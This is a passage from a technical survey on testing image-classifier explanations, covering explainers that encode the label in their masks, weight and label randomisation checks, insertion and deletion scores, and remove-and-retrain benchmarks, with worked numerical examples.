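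*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) traces the problem to the lack of a general account of where the extra predictive power comes from. The paper defines encoding through conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if, given the values of the visible pixels, the fact that the explainer selected those pixels still carries information about the label.

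In the ten-digit example, a black pixel at position 7 gives almost no information about the digit, but the selector's choice of position 7 identifies it. The problem is less obvious in the film reviews. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "great" are positive. If the explainer reveals "great" only after the classifier has predicted "positive", the chance that the review is positive rises to roughly the classifier's accuracy, so the selection adds information that the word doesn't contain. The definition also covers features that only decide a branch, because the choice of visible numbers reveals the sign of the hidden eleventh.

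The definition also explains why a mask whose shape reveals the class isn't necessarily suspect. A dog-shaped mask that shows a clearly visible dog adds nothing to what the pixels already show, but the same mask showing only sky adds information about the label that the pixels lack. Applying the test to images is difficult because it requires a good estimate of the label's probability with and without knowledge of the selection. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations generated by a large language model encode, so the problem isn't limited to pairs of networks that train together.

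### Making hidden pixels look real

REAL-X prevents codes by training the selector and predictor separately, but the predictor must then handle every possible mask, and the number of masks doubles with each added pixel. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training and changes the fill-in values instead. A code works only if the predictor can detect which pixels the selector has hidden, which is easy when they are filled with zeros. Hide&Seek replaces each hidden pixel with a value drawn at random from those the same pixel takes in the data, so a hidden pixel looks like any other.

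Ellinson and colleagues also prove that fixed fill-ins leak under weaker conditions than the 2021 lemmas require. The label only has to depend on which range a feature falls into. Suppose an ice-cream stand sells only when the temperature is at least 25 degrees. The selector can hide the temperature on every cold day, and the predictor learns that a hidden temperature means "cold". The explanations for those days then omit the temperature, even though it decides the outcome. The selector can do this for whichever range is most common, so a joint solution can omit the feature in a share of cases at least as large as that range's probability.

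For a deciding number that is negative half the time, this gives 50%. INVASE identified such a number in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek had median rates of 100%. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train on these 10,000 examples and explain another 10,000. REAL-X took 76 seconds, and INVASE took well over an hour.

The guarantee behind Hide&Seek is narrower than these results suggest. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if each replacement comes from the correct distribution given the visible features, because the altered input then has the same distribution as real data. This holds for a fixed selection, but the selector chooses features after seeing the input. Suppose a feature is pure noise, positive half the time, and the selector keeps it only if it is positive for class A or negative for class B, and replaces it otherwise. The predictor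 then receives a positive value in 75% of class A and 25% of class B, so the noise feature now helps it predict the class. With 21 such features, a majority vote identifies the class more than 99% of the time. The selector keeps about half of the noise features under this scheme, so a size penalty discourages it much more strongly than it discourages L2X's single-pixel code.

In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, without regard to neighbouring values. It still found the deciding feature in more than 99% of cases in artificial data with correlations of up to 0.9 between features. On images, however, neighbouring pixels form edges and textures, so a pixel from another picture often stands out as a speck that a convolutional network can detect. The masks are also continuous, and Hide&Seek counts a feature as important only if its mask value exceeds 0.5. A pixel at 0.4 therefore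 counts as unimportant, although 40% of its value still reaches the predictor.

In Hide&Seek's only image experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. The patches it ranked as most important were usually on the left arcs, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks, and REAL-X marked the same places. Ellinson and colleagues judged these patches by eye, without an independent evaluator such as EVAL-X. For photographs, REAL-X's separate training is therefore the better-supported way to stop an explainer from encoding the answer in the mask, although it too was tested only on digits and chest X-rays.

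## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

Hsia and colleagues' explainer would give the same explanation for any classifier that returned the same label. A saliency map can be even less informative if it stays the same when the classifier has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests to detect this fault. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, and the second trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't show what the network learned from its data.

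### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

In the weight test, the tester makes a map for the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random ones, and makes another map for the same image and class. The tester repeats this one layer or block at a time, from the class scores back towards the pixels, until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution without its extreme values, and a uniform distribution gave identical results. In a second version, the tester randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

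For the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of them right. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The tester then compares the two networks' maps of the same test images. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as the original network, the map would not show how scans relate to diagnoses. The label test needs a complete training run, which is probably why most later studies only reset weights.

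### How similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for failure. They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and is 1 when the rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average value, contrast and pattern, patch by patch. A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

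The result can depend on whether the tester keeps the signs of the map's values. In many maps, a positive value marks evidence for the class and a negative value marks evidence against it. Suppose four regions have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 before a reset and −4, −3, 2 and 1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 without the signs and −0.2 with them. Optimised masks don't have this problem because their values range from 0 to 1.

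The measured similarity also depends on the type of correlation. The maps (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a rank correlation of only 0.2, because the last three regions are in reverse order. Their Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is 0.90 because the same region dominates both. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used both measures on the maps of a vision transformer called HiT and also found higher similarity with Pearson correlation.

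### Which methods failed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues reset, on every network and dataset they tried. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

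Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. Rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks also showed this similarity when computed on absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed, and notes that some scores separated trained from randomised networks when the maps looked very similar.

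A method can also pass despite a high SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, although its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, which may keep SSIM high even when the marked region moves.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks only sharp changes in brightness, but these often include a bird's outline, where people expect to find the evidence for "bird". Adebayo and colleagues warn that this overlap can lead to confirmation bias.

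They also show how a network with random weights can produce edges, using a single convolutional layer that applies the same small filter everywhere. The network's output is the sum of the layer's activations after ReLU. For example, the input could be a row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 2 to 6. Each unit multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by 1, the pixel itself by −2 and its right neighbour by 0.5, then adds the results. The sums are −1 in the flat dark part and −3 in the flat bright part, so ReLU turns them into zero. Only the unit at the last dark pixel has a positive sum, 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at three pixels around the jump, so the map marks the edge even though the filter's weights were arbitrary.

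Multiplying a gradient by the input also adds structure to the map. The background of a handwritten digit is 0, so the product is 0 there for any gradient, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is random noise. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients reduce to such a product, so the map for a random linear classifier is a noisy copy of the image.

A map can also change a great deal and still show edges. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. In the weight test, its map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still counts the method as passing. The textbook treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

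### Why an adversarial mask passes

Every optimised mask depends on the network's weights, and an adversarial mask depends on them especially strongly. The swirls on the espresso cup were fitted to GoogLeNet's weights, so there is no reason to expect them to reappear after those weights are reset. The masks before and after would probably have a correlation near zero, which is the best possible result on a randomisation test. These tests can therefore detect maps that don't depend on the model, but they miss adversarial masks.

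An appendix by Gupta and colleagues illustrates this. They reset the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, reran their mask optimiser and judged by eye that the masks were less coherent. They did this with and without a smoothness penalty, and with and without enlarging a coarse mask. The masks with neither restriction had very low soundness on the same network, but they passed the randomisation test, as did the restricted masks.

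The appendix gives no similarity scores, and a mask's coherence doesn't quite show whether it has changed. A mask can be messy and still mark the same place as the original, or be neat and mark a different place. However, resetting only the last layer makes the test more demanding, since most of the network stays trained and the masks are likely to change less.

Other results also suggest that maps from methods that hide parts of an image depend on the trained model. Trędowicz and colleagues found that SEAMS masks for a trained network barely overlapped with those for a fully randomised one. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reset every weight of a simple network trained on artificial images, and the maps of all the methods it compared degraded completely. Every method passed this test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

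Masks also need care in testing, because masking may barely change a random network's score. If the network gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, no mask can lower the score by more than that. In the deletion game, the size penalty then favours a mask that hides almost nothing. Such a mask is nearly constant, and the correlation with a constant map is undefined. Fixing the mask's area in advance, as extremal perturbations do, makes the optimiser select a region for both networks, so the comparison is more useful.

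A mask optimiser could still fail this test if its penalties largely determine the shape of the mask. The roughness penalty in iGOS++ penalises sharp mask edges less where they follow outlines in the photograph, even when the classifier is random. A tester who finds that the trained and random classifiers produce very similar masks should repeat the comparison without that penalty.

Trained explainers need a different procedure. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network does not use the classifier after training, so resetting the classifier leaves the masks unchanged, whether or not the network learned anything from it. To find out whether it did, the tester has to train a second masking network with a randomised classifier. The masking network by Phang, Park and Geras takes the classifier's activations as input, so resetting the classifier would change the masks immediately, though part of the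 change would come from activations unlike those the network was trained on.

### Pictures with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a good method can fail this test because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network responds to it, as a trained network should. Similar maps from the two networks may therefore both be correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem, with one centred object that matches the label.

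They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to rely on one thing and ignore another. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In the second, each image could contain a digit and a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify only the one from a chosen group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

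Guided backpropagation passed in all three cases. In the example with the espresso and the baboon, its map for the fine-tuned network marked only the espresso. For a random network, and for a ResNet-18 that hadn't learned the new task, it marked both pictures. Plain gradients did the same. The paper shows example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model.

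This partly changes the verdict on guided backpropagation. On an ordinary photograph with one object, a user still can't tell from its map whether the network has learned anything. Tests of masks should therefore use pictures with at least two objects, only one of which matters for the label. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that both methods now pass, so the improved test no longer helps in choosing between them.

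### Noise and incomplete resets

A method can also pass without using the model at all. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies two factors. The first compares the patches' averages and equals 1 when they are the same. The second is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{c+2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{c+\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)},$$

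where the variance, var, measures how much the values within a patch differ, the covariance, cov, measures whether the two patches vary together, and $c$ is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and the usual $c$ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, $s$ is about 0.009. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, although it contains no information about the network or the photograph.

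Real methods benefit from this too, because gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods, since it can't separate dependence on the weights from noise in the map. If a method uses random numbers, as many mask optimisers do, the tester can run it twice on the same trained network as a control. If the two maps have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.2 with the map for the reset network, the weights clearly matter. If the correlation between the two runs is also 0.2 or lower, the test can't show whether the weights matter.

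The order of the resets creates another problem. Binder and colleagues kept the early layers of a VGG16 trained and randomised all the layers above them. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out both before and after the reset, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant. A faithful map should show this, because if the trained early layers don't respond to the lake, the later layers can't either.

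Shortcut connections have a similar effect in ResNets, because they carry activations past the layer the tester has randomised. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the 1,000 raw class scores clearly correlated with their original values, and the map stayed largely the same. The tester should therefore record how much the output has changed before treating an unchanged map as a failure. Randomising the whole network avoids most of this problem.

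Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain and integrated gradients in a test that covered the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches. This is a good reason not to reject a method on the weight test alone. But an edge detector might also do well on the blurring test if the object has most of the edges, so the result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation reflects the model.

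These objections affect some verdicts more than others. Integrated gradients, which had partly failed, passes when the signs are kept. Noise weakens the evidence that plain gradients pass. Incomplete resets cast doubt on failures where a map persisted after only a few top layers were reset. Guided backpropagation's maps on ordinary images persisted even after a complete reset, so only the objection about the choice of images weakens the verdict against it. None of the objections changes the conclusion about optimised masks, which can pass the test and still be adversarial.

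### Crop diseases

*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the weight test to a practical classifier. It trained MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, to recognise 38 healthy and diseased types of leaf, and then reset the network's weights, starting from the output layer. It averaged the rank correlations with the original maps over 40 pictures of apple leaves.

| Parts of the network reset | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
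|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM's map changed immediately, probably because its weights for the last layer's channels come directly from the final classifier. SmoothGrad's map changed much less until the reset reached the middle of the network. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that much of its map comes from the structure of the image.

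That verdict is reasonable for the first two rows, but the last row shows a much smaller difference between the methods. As before, the study used absolute gradients, which discard the signs, and each picture shows a single leaf on a plain background, covering about 60% of the image on average. Two maps can therefore agree just because both separate the leaf from the background.

The test still affects how to read SmoothGrad's other results. The highest point of its map fell on diseased tissue in 61.6% of the pictures, compared with 32.0% for Grad-CAM and about 15.6% for a random point. Diseased spots differ sharply in colour from the rest of the leaf, so a method that mainly follows contrast would find them as well. (The study located the diseased tissue by colour, since nobody had marked it by hand.)

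### Larger and pretrained models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a weight test on networks of different sizes that distinguish two classes of pet photographs. They reset ten randomly chosen layers and scored the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so higher values mean a larger change. One of their five methods, feature permutation, is a perturbation method. It replaces a 16-by-16-pixel patch with the patch in the same position from other photographs and measures how the result changes.

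| Network | Feature permutation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.762 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.934 | 0.575 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.560 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.714 | 0.570 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.929 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.880 | 0.571 |

The perturbation method's maps changed more than Grad-CAM's on every network. They changed more in the larger ResNet and DenseNet than in the smaller ones, but less in the larger vision transformer, so size alone doesn't predict the result. Resetting ten layers affects more than half of ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of ResNet-101, so the resets weren't equally severe. Damage to one layer may also grow as it passes through the many layers of a deep network.

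Pretraining on ImageNet had a more consistent effect. In ResNet-50, it raised the change from 0.857 to 0.986 for feature permutation and from 0.593 to 0.904 for Grad-CAM. But the pretrained networks' maps weren't reliably better at locating the regions people marked. Of 60 comparisons across three datasets, pretrained networks did better in 15, networks trained from scratch did at least as well in 15, and 30 showed no significant difference. A map can therefore depend more strongly on learned weights without highlighting the expected object more often.

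### A random network as the null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the weight test into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A random network is comparable to the salmon because it has learned nothing that an explanation could describe.

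The tester first chooses a number $T$ that measures how good an explanation is. For a saliency map, it could be the correlation between the importance scores and the real effects of changing each region. The tester computes $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ random copies, running the complete explanation method on each copy. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

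With 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the trained network and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does. With 100 copies, it can fall to about 0.01.

This procedure compares how well the maps work instead of how much they look alike. A method that returns random noise would normally fail, because its $T$ is about zero on every network. The procedure also replaces a vague impression of similarity with a stated error rate.

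The paper's experiments use language models, but they show why the choice of baseline matters. In BERT, a language model from 2018, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of every layer much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than in 100 randomly reset copies of BERT, because part of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers. The crop study has the same weakness because it compares SmoothGrad with a random point. SmoothGrad on a randomised network would be a more informative baseline.

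The statistical version still doesn't detect an adversarial mask. Suppose $T$ is the drop in the class score that the optimised mask causes. The swirls reduced GoogLeNet's espresso score to about zero, while a random network's score starts near 0.001 and can barely fall. No random copy could match GoogLeNet's drop, so the swirls would get the lowest possible p-value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the null hypothesis to fit the question, and lists alternatives such as resetting only some blocks, shuffling labels or using a partly trained network. These all change what the network has learned, but to detect an artifact, the tester has to keep the trained network and remove the evidence from the image, as the absent-class test does.

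## Measuring whether the map ranks pixels correctly

A map can depend on the trained classifier and still rank the pixels incorrectly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that test the ranking on the classifier itself. The usual alternative was to compare the map with a box people had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, that comparison penalises a map for correctly marking the road.

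### Insertion and deletion by hand

Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of claimed importance, and insertion adds them in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas. Each score is the area under the resulting curve of class probability. A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion.

Take a photograph of a dog with four equal regions, and suppose the tester paints removed pixels grey. The "dog" probabilities below are invented.

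| Order of removal | Nothing removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Scattered pixels from all four regions | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.138 |

Each step is 0.25 wide, and the two end values count half, so the first row gives

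$$0.25\times\Big(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.30+0.10+0.05+\tfrac{0}{2}\Big)=0.225 .$$

Inserting the head first onto a grey canvas produces the second row's images in reverse order, so the first map's insertion score is 0.725. If both scores use the same fill-in, a map's insertion score always equals the deletion score of the reversed map.

Petsiuk and colleagues fill in missing pixels differently for insertion and deletion. For insertion, they start with a blurred copy of the photograph, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

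The third map in the table ranks scattered pixels first. Removing them leaves most of the dog visible, but the holes may cause the classifier to label the picture a crossword, as Jain and colleagues found with scattered black squares. This map gets the best deletion score of the three, although it identifies no part of the dog. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the aim in deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is also what an adversarial attack does.

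*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes a rival to the black-box method RISE, prefers deletion to insertion. It argues that deletion tests images close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, a black one in this paper. But adversarial examples are also close to the original, so closeness is little protection against them. The paper also found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, and uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion.

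Comparing papers also requires that they use the same stopping point. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies change every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Scores that a method has already optimised

Methods that play the deletion game, such as FGVis, optimise almost exactly what the deletion score measures, so a good score mainly shows that the optimiser worked. If the optimiser found an artifact, the same artifact appears in the test and counts as a success, especially when the method and the test fill in deleted pixels the same way.

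*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* makes the insertion and deletion scores part of the classifier's training objective. This may make the classifier easier to explain, but the scores are then no longer independent evidence about the explanations. A builder needs at least one test that was not used in the optimisation, preferably one that removes pixels in a different way.

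### Cropping instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal designed such a test. It is the cropping score that Chang and colleagues used to compare fill-ins. The classifier sees only the smallest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, enlarged to its input size. The crop contains no fill-in and no mask edges. Its score is

$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,0.05)\big)-\log p ,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture, $p$ is the class probability for the crop, and lower is better. A crop of 25% with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. Halving the area improves the score as long as the probability falls by less than half. Below 5% of the picture, a smaller crop earns nothing more.

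For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the average score was 0.318 for Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, 0.451 for plain gradients and 0.284 for boxes people drew around the objects. The whole picture scored 1.366, and a central box covering half the picture scored 0.645. Almost all of the central box's advantage over the whole picture comes from its size, since the logarithm of one half is −0.69. The classifier recognised the central crops only slightly better than the whole pictures.

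Cropping removes the artifact from the test, but a wrong explanation can still pass. A rectangle around the swirls on the espresso cup's rim would contain most of the cup, so the classifier would probably recognise the crop. It would be less likely to recognise a crop around the marks in the sky beside the maypole. The test also ignores how the map ranks pixels inside the rectangle, and a single stray pixel in a corner can make the rectangle much larger.

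### Baselines that know nothing about the classifier

Gupta and colleagues ran all three tests on the Imagenette photographs and ResNet-50 from their soundness comparison, again including the random map and the central blob.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Crop test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard settings | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
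| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| iGOS++ | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.36 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.85 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.97 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

The blob matches the optimised masks on insertion and beats them on the crop test, although it uses neither the classifier nor the image. Any method that tends to mark the centre benefits in the same way when subjects are centred, so an insertion score of 0.74 on such photographs is weak evidence by itself.

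The blob comes last on deletion, while the random map does better than three of the five methods, probably again because scattered holes disrupt the classifier sooner than a solid hole in the middle does. Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion carries little signal on these data. The random map's two scores are equal, as expected with the same fill-in, because a random order is still random when reversed.

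Other measures multiply the photograph by the map and compare the class probability before and after. Average drop is the mean relative loss of probability, and average increase is the share of images whose probability rises. Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, keeps the whole picture except for one corner pixel. On ResNet-50 it scores better than Grad-CAM on both measures, with an average drop of 0.8% compared with 12.2%, and an average increase of 46.0% compared with 44.4%.

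Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, therefore add a measure called average gain. If $p_i$ is the probability for image $i$ and $o_i$ the probability after masking, it is

$$\mathrm{AG}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-p_i)}{1-p_i}.$$

A rise from 0.800 to 0.801 counts as a full success for average increase but contributes only 0.5% to average gain. Fake-CAM's average gain is 1.6%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM and 68.8% for Opti-CAM.

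Average gain exposes Fake-CAM, but it is a seriously flawed measure of faithfulness because it rewards masks that make the classifier more confident than it was on the clean image, an increase that the soundness score penalises. Opti-CAM's lead on average gain is unsurprising, since it chooses its map to maximise the class score of the masked image. On ResNet-50, it did worse than Grad-CAM on both insertion (62.0% against 66.3%, where higher is better) and deletion (19.7% against 14.7%, where lower is better), neither of which it optimises. Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps.

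They also used the hand-drawn object boxes as maps for VGG16. Keeping only the pixels inside the box lowered the class probability by 67.2% on average, while keeping only those outside lowered it by 44.0%. The background fill may have caused part of the difference, but the result casts doubt on using overlap with the object to judge whether an explanation is correct.

### Removing pixels and training again

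Accuracy may fall after a deletion because the removed pixels mattered or because the classifier was never trained on images with such holes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separate these causes by retraining. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), first computes a map for every training and test image. It then replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour and trains five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. Because the new networks are trained on images with replaced pixels, a large loss of accuracy suggests that the map ranked informative pixels highly.

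The case for retraining is strong. A ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet images was only 0.5% accurate when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. Networks trained on images with the pixels removed reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on clean images. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar inputs.

Hooker and colleagues also tried an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

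On ImageNet, a collection of food photographs and a collection of bird photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and usually worse. Applying SmoothGrad to them didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random. None of the 18 methods and variants tested was an occlusion method.

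Retraining weakens the benchmark because the new network can use evidence that the original ignored. In Żołna and colleagues' example of pictures containing the same image twice, a classifier might use only the left-hand copy. A correct map marks that copy, but a network retrained without it uses the right-hand copy, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features may show no effect until all of them are gone, and they remove pixels in several stages partly for this reason. Even then, low accuracy shows that the removed pixels were informative about the labels, but doesn't prove that the original model used them.

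### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining also lets the new networks use the mask itself as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the tester greys it out. The retrained network can still predict the label from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

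They make the argument exact with mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the last is the information the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled image. A grey fill-in leaves the mask plainly visible in the image, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result.

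The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill-in that hides the mask. They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

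If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 from the direct neighbours and 0.1 from the diagonal ones, for a total of 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves all their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages. A small network trained to find the filled pixels was almost never wrong when they were filled with a constant colour, but made many more mistakes with this method.

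The new fill-in changed the rankings of the eight methods tested. A tester can remove the most important pixels first, where a fast drop in accuracy is good, or the least important first, where a slow drop is good. The two orders should rank the methods in roughly the same way. The rank correlation between them was −0.01 with a constant colour and 0.61 with the new fill-in. A leaking mask keeps accuracy high, which hurts a method when the most important pixels are removed first and helps it when the least important are. SmoothGrad on integrated gradients had been the worst of four variants in one order and the best in the other, but with the new fill-in it was the best in both. It now ranked above SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found on larger images.

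Retraining also became largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD (remove and debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. EVAL-X avoids the same leak by training on random masks.

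### Blurrier maps score better

Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the advantage of smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. Extremal perturbations (Fong and colleagues' mask optimiser) and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. With smoothed maps, InputIBA did about as well as both.

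Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, systematically tested how blurring a finished map affects its ROAR and ROAD results. The blur uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the classifier. If a test measures that information, blurring shouldn't improve the result. But in 81 comparisons across three datasets, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times, though many of the improvements were small.

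The cause is probably the shape of the holes. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing half the pixels at random left retrained networks 71.0% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them 28.2% accurate. Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, so a network can fill in many scattered holes but not one large one.

In a two-pixel example by Song and colleagues, the label is always the value of the left pixel, and a faithful map marks the left pixel for some classifiers and the right pixel for others. A fixed map that always marks the left pixel gets a better ROAR score, although it contains no information about any classifier. Smooth masks have real advantages in soundness, but smoothness alone also raises their scores. When comparing masks, it therefore makes sense to blur all maps equally or to include solid blocks of the same area as a baseline.

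### Pictures with a known answer

A tester who plants the evidence in an image can check directly whether a map found it, instead of inferring this from a score. Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark (2019) pastes objects cut from COCO photographs onto pictures of scenes. The tester can use the same images to train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. A good method should give the object more importance for the first classifier than for the second. Hesse and colleagues' FunnyBirds (2023) draws artificial birds from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The tester can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch or mask edge, and compare the actual change in the classifier's score with the importance the map gave the beak.

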